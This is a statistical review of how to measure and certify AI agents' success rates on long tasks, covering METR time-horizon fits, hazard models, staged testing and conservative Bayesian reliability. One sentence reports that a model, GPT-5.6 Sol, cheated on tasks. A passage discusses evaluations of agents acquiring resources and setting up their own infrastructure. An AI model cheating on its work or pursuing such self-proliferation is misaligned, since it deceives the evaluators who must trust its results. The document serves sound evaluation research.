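Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They started from the logistic curve with a common slope and built two more flexible models. The first replaces the logarithm of task length with a spline, a smooth curve that here can only rise and is the same for all agents. The second comes from item-response theory, which designers of school tests use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. This model gives each task a hidden difficulty made up of a part that depends on task length, a part common to its family and a part of its own. It also allows for correlation between an agent's runs on the same task.

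They fitted the models to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the rest. On all 12 measures, both models predicted better on average than the logistic curve with a common slope. Most of the gain came from agents with 50 percent horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizon estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the three fits are nearly identical.

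The difference arises because, in the data, task difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly as METR assumes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

The flat stretch no longer affects the 50 percent horizon of the strongest agents, but their 95 percent horizon now falls within it. METR's curve puts that horizon at about 5 minutes for Opus 4.6, and the version with easy tasks set to success puts it at about 22 minutes. If difficulty barely changes over the flat stretch, an agent that succeeds on 95 percent of 3-minute tasks will succeed on nearly the same share of 30-minute tasks. A one-point change in its measured success rate could then move its 95 percent horizon across most of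 the stretch, so it would be better for evaluators to report the success rate on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes than a horizon within that range.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's horizons track their own model's estimates of general ability almost perfectly, and more closely than they track that model's time horizons. METR's chart may therefore rank agents well but convert their ability into hours less well. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the relation between task length and difficulty to stay the same beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again or steepen, and a fit to shorter tasks would not show this.

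### Noise in the human times

The curve treats every task length as exact, but the lengths are also estimates. Barry measured their error by comparing several people's times on the same task, and by comparing METR's advance estimates with the times people later took. About 80 percent of individual baselines are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80 percent of advance estimates are within a factor of 4. METR uses advance estimates for most of its long tasks.

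Random errors in task length estimates do not cancel out. Many of the longest tasks in a suite are there because someone overestimated their length, and an agent that solves one gets credit for a longer task than it has done. This raises the 50 percent horizon for agents near the top of the suite. The errors lower the 80 percent horizon, because some tasks listed as short are really long. When agents fail these tasks, the fitted curve understates their reliability on short tasks.

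Barry tried two corrections. He first capped all task lengths at 8 hours, reasoning that several tasks truly take at least that long. This lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. The second correction, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

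For Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent to 1 hour 16 minutes. It also brought the different curves closer together, with four versions giving 50 percent horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The common-slope curve had given the lowest estimate before the correction, and its estimate fell by only 6 percent. Barry warns against relying on these numbers. Adding noise similar to what the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by as much as 150 percent. He thinks the best models' 50 percent horizons would likely fall by about 30 percent, but he cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

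Other errors in human times have the opposite effect. Barry's note leaves out failed baselines, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would lengthen horizons. Correcting for noise and for failed baselines could therefore roughly cancel out at 50 percent success, while at 80 percent both corrections raise the horizon.

The particular tasks in a suite can matter as much. About 15 percent of the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are public. When Barry left them out, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He concludes that a few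 tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon.

The risk is greater when outsiders know what the tasks are about. *How to game the METR plot* observed that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best 2025 models, and that the topic of each was public. A laboratory could raise its models' measured horizons by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally.

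Finally, Barry describes an error in METR's program, which until 3 March 2026 subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the score, a common way to keep fits from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50 percent horizons of strong agents and lowered 80 percent horizons in general. Correcting the error reduced recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

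### Does the curve describe a typical task or a random one?

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. An 80 percent horizon could therefore mean either the length at which the agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds on 80 percent of all tasks of that length. Certification needs the second, which averages over easy and hard tasks.

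The readings differ more at high success rates. Suppose that a third of the tasks of some length are typical, a third are easier, with odds of success 20 times better, and a third are harder, with odds 20 times worse:

| Success on a typical task | Average over all tasks of that length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 94% |

At a 50 percent success rate, the effects of easy and hard tasks on the average cancel out. At higher rates, easy tasks can raise the average only slightly, while hard tasks can lower it a lot.

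In February 2026, Jonas Moss argued that METR's figures described typical tasks and therefore overstated 80 percent horizons roughly tenfold. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results with a Bayesian item-response model, in which each task's difficulty depends on its length plus a random component. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss estimated 21 minutes for a typical task but 0.8 minutes when averaged over tasks. For the best models of the time, his averaged estimate was about 6 minutes.

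Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve is closer to an average over tasks. METR fits the curve to every run on every task, without computing the difficulty of a typical task, so the results at one hour include one-hour tasks that agents always solve and others they never solve. This spread in difficulty flattens the fitted curve, which shortens the 80 percent horizon. For the latest model in Moss's data, which Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes as an average, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Moss conceded that he was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but he doubted that it was an average either, since METR never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks.

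Barry had built his own Bayesian model, which also averages over tasks. For recent leading models, its 80 percent horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were much shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from the tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of equal length appear to vary enormously. Barry computed the spread in difficulty and the horizons using only tasks that people had been timed completing. Moss agreed that this would explain why his horizons were shorter.

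Barry's argument on the tenfold claim is stronger. The noise in METR's estimated times inflates Moss's spread, and Barry's correction for noise raises METR's 80 percent horizons. But the data constrain even the 80 percent horizon only weakly. Competent analysts using much the same results put this horizon for leading models anywhere from a tenth of METR's figure to twice it, and Moss thinks the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

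Moss's main claim was about growth over time, and none of the replies overturned it. He fitted four growth trends to models' abilities, and they matched the past about equally well. Under three of them, agents reach an average success rate of 80 percent on month-long tasks, with estimated dates of October 2030 for exponential growth in the horizon, June 2029 for a flexible power law and January 2029 for a quadratic trend. Under the fourth, ability levels off and agents almost never reach that rate. Kwa suggested including results back to 2019, which he expected to favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. Moss added earlier models and got similar results.

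### What the curve adds to counts at 80, 95 and 99 percent

Barry's fits to Opus 4.6 show how far the answer depends on reasonable choices. His note gives the 50 and 80 percent horizons, or the percentages needed to recover them, and the formula for each curve gives the rest:

| Fit to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 h | 70 min | 5 min | 19 s |
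| Logistic curve, common slope | 8.4 h | 96 min | 15 min | 2 min |
| METR's logistic curve, corrected for noise | 7.6 h | 76 min | 10 min | 71 s |
| Weibull curve, corrected for noise | 6.8 h | 74 min | 8 min | 41 s |

At an 80 percent success rate, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 1.4, which is smaller than the sampling error. They differ by a factor of 3 at 95 percent and by more than 6 at 99 percent, before accounting for sampling error.

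At 80 percent success, the curve adds information within the lengths the suite covers. Counting successes requires at least 14 tasks of about the same length, and METR's original suite had only 14 between 1 and 4 hours. The curve can combine them with results on shorter and longer tasks. Marcus similarly says that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for measurement at 80 percent even when models have outgrown them at 50. A strong agent's 80 percent horizon is around an hour or two, so the suite has tasks on either side of it. To certify an agent this way, evaluators would use the lower end of the bootstrap interval for the 80 percent horizon, and check that it does not fall below the required length after they apply a common slope and a correction for noise.

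Marcus expects even more room at 95 percent, and the suite does have many tasks around a strong agent's 95 percent horizon. But those tasks take minutes, and at that scale length hardly predicts difficulty. Evaluators could certify a 95 percent success rate for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes without assuming any curve if the agent succeeded on 59 out of 59 independent tasks in that range.

According to the fitted curve, an agent needs a 50 percent horizon far longer than the suite can measure to reach high success rates on week-long (40-hour) tasks. With a slope of 1, the required horizon is 160 hours for 80 percent success, 760 hours for 95 percent and 3,960 hours, or about two years of full-time work, for 99 percent. With a slope of 0.6, the figures are about 400, 5,400 and 85,000 hours.

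An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 760 hours and a slope of 1 would succeed on 99 percent of 8-hour tasks and 96 percent of 30-hour tasks. On METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, its expected number of failures would be about one at most. One failure is too little data to estimate a 50 percent horizon 25 times longer than the longest task, and a single broken task would produce the same result. The fitted success rates would then depend on the curve's assumed shape and on stray failures on short tasks, while counting successes and failures on the 31 long tasks would still give a valid lower bound of 86 percent.

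A fitted curve does not help certify a 99 percent success rate. Fitting it at that level would take 300 diverse tasks per length band, by Kwa's estimate. With that many good tasks of the right length, evaluators could certify 99 percent from the count of successes alone if the agent succeeded on every task.

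## Inferring success on long tasks from shorter pieces

Evaluators can build a thousand one-hour tasks far more easily than a thousand week-long ones. If they knew how an agent's failures accumulate as work gets longer, they could test the agent on short tasks and calculate its success rate on long ones. The calculation depends on the agent's hazard, the rate at which it fails per hour of task length given that it has not failed yet.

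### A constant hazard and its half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is roughly constant. The agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, except that human working time takes the place of clock time:

success rate = (1/2)^(t / h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the half-life, which equals the 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. Dividing the work into shorter tasks doesn't change the chance of finishing all of it, so the agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

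Ord found that this curve fits METR's original results about as well as the logistic curve does, with one parameter instead of two. It implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The 99 percent horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, agents would reach 99 percent success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50 percent.

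A constant hazard would let short tasks replace long ones hour for hour. An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of 40-hour tasks has a half-life of about 2,759 hours. The zero-failure formula works for hours as it does for trials, so certifying that level takes a failure-free record of T hours, where

(1/2)^(T / 2,759) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 2,759 × log₂(20), or about 12,000 hours

The record could consist of 299 forty-hour tasks or about 12,000 one-hour tasks. The short tasks are easier to build, but the total amount of work is the same. Certifying a 95 percent success rate on 40-hour tasks takes about 2,300 hours, and certifying 80 percent takes about 540.

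A set of short tasks must also contain a much smaller share of broken tasks than a set of long ones. An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of 40-hour tasks would fail only about 1 in 4,000 one-hour tasks. If 1 in 1,000 one-hour tasks were broken, a flawless agent would appear to succeed on only 96 percent of 40-hour tasks.

### Signs of a falling hazard

Ord noticed that human success rates don't follow his constant-hazard curve. METR's human baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be about 6 percent, but it was still above 20 percent. They may have been better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes, or the average may have mixed strong people with weak ones.

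In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape k determines whether the hazard falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1). Hamilton estimated a k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The consistency of this result persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

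Short tasks would be more informative if the hazard fell as a task went on. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, a 40-hour task has only about 9 times the risk of a one-hour task, so about 2,700 one-hour tasks without a failure would certify 99 percent success on 40-hour tasks. However, this calculation relies on the Weibull curve near 100 percent success, where its predictions differ sharply from the logistic curve's. Hamilton found that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well, and he estimates that distinguishing them would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 very easy tasks.

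### Why the success curve does not determine the hazard

In November 2026, Zhao proved that a falling curve of this kind doesn't show that any agent's hazard falls within a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

A simple case shows how. Suppose that the agent has a constant hazard λ on each task, but that λ varies between tasks, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The success rate at length t is the average over all tasks:

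∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t / h)

This is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. Its overall hazard falls as t grows, even though each task's hazard is constant, because at large t the agent already fails nearly all high-λ tasks, and low-λ tasks add failures only slowly.

Zhao's general model gives each task its own difficulty, Z, which multiplies the hazard:

success rate on one task = exp(−Z × (t / s)^k)

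A logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task shape k at or above β. With a slope of 0.6, the hazard within each task could fall, stay constant or rise. The curve would be the same in each case, so adding more tasks would not show which is true. A fitted Weibull shape likewise gives only a lower limit for k. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, although the true within-task shape was 1.

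The cause of the decline matters for certification. If the agent's own hazard fell as it worked, the decline might carry over to other kinds of task. If the decline comes from METR's mix of easy and hard tasks, it is specific to that mix, and a laboratory would need to estimate a separate curve for its research work.

Evaluators can plan for the least favourable mix, in which all tasks are equally hard. They then need 298 × 40^k one-hour tasks without a failure to certify 99 percent on 40-hour tasks:

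| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | One-hour tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 2,700 |
| 1 | Constant | 11,900 |
| 1.5 | Rises | 75,400 |
| 2 | Rises | 477,000 |

*Tasks that an agent must complete without a failure, assuming that long tasks have the same range of difficulty Z as short ones.*

If the hazard doesn't rise, 12,000 one-hour tasks are therefore enough, whatever the mix. Otherwise, evaluators need either far more tasks or reliable knowledge of how difficulty varies.

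### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice provides the information that the curve lacks. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed is

exp(−2Z × (t / s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t / s)^k)

Two successes on a task of length t are therefore as likely as one success on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. With a constant hazard (k = 1), succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. With k = 2, it is only as hard as succeeding once at a 1.4-hour task, because the risk is concentrated late in the longer task and a second one-hour run does not reach that part. Evaluators can measure the distance between the two curves and solve for k.

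Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs on both versions of its suite. The 95 percent interval for k did not lie entirely below 1 in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, so the data do not show a falling hazard. For leading models, the data suggest a rising hazard. On the original suite, the intervals for all five models with 50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes lay entirely above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The median estimates for leading models correspond to a k of about 2.6 on the original suite and 1.9 on Time Horizon 1.1.

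This evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. On Time Horizon 1.1, nine of the ten leading models had intervals entirely above 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. On Time Horizon 1.1, a leftover correlation between runs of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, would be enough to move the estimates back to a constant hazard.

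Even if k is above 1, agents may not be getting worse as they work. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so Zhao must assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Long tasks might instead be harder per hour from the start. Either way, a record on short tasks would overstate an agent's success on long tasks of comparable difficulty.

### Experiments that follow agents step by step

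To separate these explanations, experimenters need tasks of several lengths. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on four families of synthetic tasks. In one family, the agent follows a chain of links and can find each link only by inspecting the previous one. Every added link is the same kind of work, so if the hazard per step were constant, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at 8 steps. The table compares this prediction with the results for the three models that did best at 8 steps.

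| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

The published rates appear to come from 15 trials each, so chance could explain the shortfall for DeepSeek-V3, but the other two shortfalls are too large for that. An evaluator who had tested Qwen2.5-72B only at 2 and 4 steps would have seen no failures.

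A constant hazard per step still described the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task across all four families. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. That evidence is weaker because the average seems to include runs that had already gone wrong. Mittal found that agents rarely recover from an error, so accuracy would fall during a run even with a constant hazard. The models are also well behind the current best, and the tasks are artificial.

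Khanal and colleagues compared success on real tasks of different lengths with what a constant hazard would predict, treating tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as those of 5 minutes or less. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76 percent of the short tasks, which predicts 33 percent on the longer ones, but it succeeded on 22 percent. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than constant compounding predicts. Their strongest models, however, did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93 percent on the short tasks to 85 percent on the longer ones, compared with a prediction of 74 percent, and it succeeded on 80 percent of tasks that take people two hours or more.

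Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster declines to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. But if a single error is enough to ruin a run, what the agent does afterwards can't lower its chance of success. Some of the paper's data fit the simpler explanation that the longer tasks are harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1 percent on the shortest tasks to 25 percent on the longest.

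*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite departure from independence on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. For both models tested, multiplying the average success rates of the individual steps understated the chance of getting through them all, at every length beyond a few steps. This happens when some runs go well throughout and others go badly throughout. If half of an agent's runs are flawless and the other half fail at every step, its average success rate per step is 50 percent. Multiplying that rate over ten steps predicts a 0.1 percent chance of getting through them all, but the true chance is 50 percent.

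The simple calculation also fails when agents can recover from errors. If every step has to be right, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has less than an even chance of getting through 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this only a baseline, since an agent that notices and repairs its errors can still succeed. In the paper's own model, long-run success depends mainly on the rate of such repairs. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), similarly treats independent compounding as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. It finds that runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. Evaluators therefore can't calculate a week-long success rate from the accuracy of single steps, and they don't know whether the result would be too high or too low.

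### Certifying a long task stage by stage

Evaluators can avoid assuming anything about the hazard by testing every part of the long task itself. Suppose that a 40-hour task always passes through five 8-hour stages, and that the agent's chance of completing each stage from a correct starting point is p₁ to p₅. Its chance of completing the whole task is the product, P. If evaluators run every stage n times, the chance that no run fails is

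p₁ⁿ × p₂ⁿ × p₃ⁿ × p₄ⁿ × p₅ⁿ = Pⁿ

This is also the chance that n complete runs would all succeed, so the two records give the same lower bound on P. Certifying 99 percent takes 299 runs of each stage without a failure, or 1,495 stage runs in total. These add up to 11,960 hours of task length, the same as 299 complete runs, but the stages can run in parallel, so testing can finish sooner.

The equivalence also holds if the plan allows one failure. Evaluators then need 473 runs of every stage, with at most one failure across all the stages combined. Certifying each stage separately takes more runs. To guarantee 99 percent on the whole task, each of the five stages would need a success rate of 99.8 percent. Certifying that rate would take 1,491 runs per stage with no failures, about five times the 299 needed when the stages are certified together with no failures.

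Running any stage fewer times than the others weakens the result, because all of the agent's failures might occur in that stage. If evaluators ran four stages 299 times each and the fifth only 59 times, and saw no failures, they could certify only a 95 percent success rate for the whole task. The final stages of long projects are probably the hardest to prepare, so evaluators may be tempted to run them fewer times.

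Splitting tasks into stages doesn't reduce the number of long tasks needed either. To certify a success rate for a population of tasks, evaluators would still have to draw 299 different tasks and run every stage of each one.

The method assumes that an agent starting from a prepared state behaves like one that has reached that point on its own. When this assumption is wrong, the method can overestimate the success rate. For example, an agent might write a data-cleaning script with a subtle bug that passes the check at the end of the first stage but ruins the analysis two stages later. If the later stage were tested separately, it would start from a correct script, and the agent would pass.

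A prepared state also changes what the agent can see of its earlier work. In Mittal's experiments, agents that received a shortened history deteriorated faster with length than agents that kept all of it, so starting a stage with a brief summary could make an agent look worse than it is. Evaluators could instead start each stage from states the agent had reached itself, with its full history. But each stage would then have to wait for the previous one, which would lose most of the time saved by splitting the task.

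### Showing that success is rare

Evaluators can show that an agent almost never succeeds at a long task with far less work if they split the task into stages. The agent's success rates at each stage multiply, and the product of several small numbers is tiny. Splitting doesn't bring the same saving for a reliable agent, whose failure rates at each stage roughly add up.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method based on this in 2024, for dangerous tasks such as an agent acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. They divide the task into ordered milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one and run it a few times there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one of their results, from a task with four milestones where two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone.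 Using a Bayesian calculation, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete run would succeed. With complete runs alone, evaluators would need about 10,000 failures in a row to support a similar bound, compared with the 40 milestone failures recorded for each model.

We learn little about any single milestone from ten failures, since an agent with a 25 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. But the agent has to pass all four milestones, and it is very unlikely to have been that unlucky at every one.

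An agent in the real world may try many times, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the same 40 failures would cover. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt and require, at 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent's chance of ever finishing the task is at most 1 percent. The answer depends on what a failure costs the agent:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation.
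- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record covers only 10 attempts, because the agent needs just four successes in total, in any pattern.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task within a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. Real agents can often save their work, so the larger number may be closer to what evaluators would need.

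These certificates require that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the rate measured in the test, whatever happened earlier in its attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not check this. Suppose an agent finds a working approach in one campaign out of ten, and passes every milestone in that campaign and none in the others. Each milestone tested separately has a success rate of 10 percent, which suggests a 1 percent chance of passing two in a row, but the true chance is 10 percent.

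Also, an agent that fails at a prescribed milestone might still finish the task in a way that skips it. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate an agent's success rate on complete runs, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list this finding among the limits of their own calculation.

The same departures from the model have opposite effects on the two kinds of claim:

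| Departure from the model | Success on the whole task, compared with the product of the stages | Certifying a high success rate | Showing that success is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can take other routes | Higher | Still sound | Can be wrong |
| Some runs go well throughout | Higher | Still sound | Can be wrong |
| Hidden flaws carry over from earlier stages | Lower | Can be wrong | Still sound |

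Evaluators who want to certify an agent need to look hardest for flaws that would be hidden by starting the agent from a prepared state. Evaluators who want to show that success is rare need some complete runs, in which the agent can choose its own approach.

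## Evidence from earlier knowledge and from real use

Testing a long task in stages saves calendar time, but certifying a 99 percent success rate on week-long tasks still takes about 12,000 hours' worth of work if the hazard is constant. Evaluators could use fewer new test tasks if they already had good reason to think the agent was reliable, or if they could count the work agents do every day for paying users and for the laboratories that build them.

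### Adding prior belief to test results

In Bayesian statistics, evaluators state how plausible they find each possible success rate before the test. This is their prior. They combine it with the results to get a posterior, which states how plausible each rate is afterward. The usual choice for counts of successes is the beta-binomial model, in which the prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. After s successes and f failures, the parameters simply grow:

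prior Beta(a, b) → posterior Beta(a + s, b + f)

The parameters of a beta prior act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Evaluators certify the agent if the posterior probability that its success rate meets the requirement is at least 95 percent.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After n trials without a failure, the posterior probability that the rate is below 99 percent is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. This first drops below 5 percent at 298 trials, one fewer than the zero-failure test requires. The difference is also one trial when failures occur. With one failure, for example, the agent needs 472 trials instead of 473.

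Other priors that look neutral can change the required number of trials more. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which statisticians often use, only 191 trials without a failure are required. This prior puts about 6 percent of its weight on success rates above 99 percent, compared with 1 percent for the uniform prior. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99 percent would pass the 191-trial test about 15 percent of the time.

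If evaluators add k earlier successes to the uniform prior, they need k fewer trials. With 200 earlier successes, 98 new trials without a failure are enough. But this prior already implies an 87 percent probability that the agent meets the 99 percent requirement before the new trials. If the true success rate is only 98 percent, the agent has a 14 percent chance of passing the 98-trial test, compared with 0.2 percent for the 299-trial test. The Bayesian 95 percent is a degree of belief, and it limits how often weak agents pass only to the extent that the prior is accurate.

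### What could justify a prior for a new model

Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, lists the kinds of evidence that engineers use before testing a program: formal analysis of its code, its performance in operation, the record of similar systems and improvements in development methods. Formal analysis helps little with a language model, because nobody can yet prove that its billions of learned numbers produce correct work. The most obvious source for a prior is the record of the model's predecessors.

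The previous version's record usually includes failures. Suppose it succeeded on 970 of 1,000 comparable tasks, and evaluators count all those results as the new version's own. The new version would then need about 3,000 further trials without a failure to certify 99 percent, ten times as many as with the uniform prior. If evaluators gave the old results a tenth of their weight, counting them as 97 successes and 3 failures, the new version would still need 672 trials without a failure. Using the old results reduces the number of trials only if the previous version was nearly perfect, which evaluators would have had to establish first.

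A new model can also fail in ways that its predecessors did not. For example, even a large number of honest successes by earlier models would not have predicted how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Earlier successes deserve full weight only if the new version is at least as reliable on every kind of task in the population, which is roughly what the test is meant to check.

### Reliability that testing cannot reach

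Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Civil aviation, for example, expects catastrophic failures of a flight-critical system to occur less than once in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical test could show that a system meets this standard. By the rule of three, such a test would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

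Butler and Finelli also considered running several independently written versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. They rejected this because nobody could show by experiment that the versions failed independently at such low rates. Evaluators who test an agent stage by stage make a comparable assumption about the prepared starting points they use for each stage.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If assessors start with no strong beliefs, a stretch of operation without a failure gives them only about even odds that the next stretch of the same length will also be free of failures. The beta-binomial model with a uniform prior gives the same result. After n successes in a row, the probability that the next m attempts all succeed is

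(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

An agent that has completed n out of n tasks has a slightly better than even chance of completing the next n. For example, an agent that has completed 5 out of 5 week-long tasks has a 55 percent chance of completing the next 5. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that assessors can claim far more than this only if they already believed very strongly in the system's reliability before the test.

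Driverless cars raise the same problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving 24 hours a day at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. For a fleet about as safe as those drivers, estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

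If an agent's failure rate is constant over time, 99 percent success on 40-hour tasks allows one failure in about 4,000 hours, a rate some 250,000 times higher than the aviation limit. But evidence is harder to gather for agents, because each trial is a different week-long task that someone has to build and score, while a car or a flight computer can produce hours of evidence by running.

### The most sceptical prior that fits a stated belief

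Few assessors can honestly describe their beliefs as an exact probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London have helped develop, does not require one. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, assessors specify the few beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with them, and report the result from the prior least favourable to the system.

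For example, evaluators might believe with probability θ that an agent's failure rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is at most q, where q is larger than ε. The least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above q, where an agent narrowly misses the requirement and is hardest to catch. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the agent meets the requirement is at least

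θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Certifying 99 percent, which means setting q to 1 percent, takes these numbers of trials:

| Belief before the test | Success rate is at least 99.5% | Success rate is at least 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,021 | 569 |
| 50% | 585 | 326 |
| 80% | 310 | 173 |
| 90% | 149 | 83 |

*Trials without a failure that bring the most sceptical posterior probability to 95 percent.*

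Evaluators need fewer than the ordinary 299 trials only if they are already at least 56 percent sure that the agent succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, or 81 percent sure that it succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. A more moderate belief makes the test longer. The belief has to come from other evidence, since a test alone would need 2,995 trials without a failure to establish 99.9 percent. If the belief is wrong, the short tests offer little protection. An agent with a true success rate of just under 99 percent would pass the 83-trial test about 43 percent of the time.

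A single failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, unless the evaluators also commit to a lower limit on the failure rate. Without that limit, the stated belief is consistent with a prior that puts the whole probability θ on a failure rate of zero, which the failure disproves.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) extends the method to future performance by finding the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. Suppose evaluators are 50 percent sure that an agent succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time, and it then completes 299 tasks without a failure. Under the least favourable prior consistent with that belief, it has about a 93 percent chance of completing the next 40 as well. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised for a year may find this probability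 more useful than a bound on its success rate.

These figures assume independent trials. Salako warned in the 2022 paper that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". He proposed building doubts about independence into the assessment.

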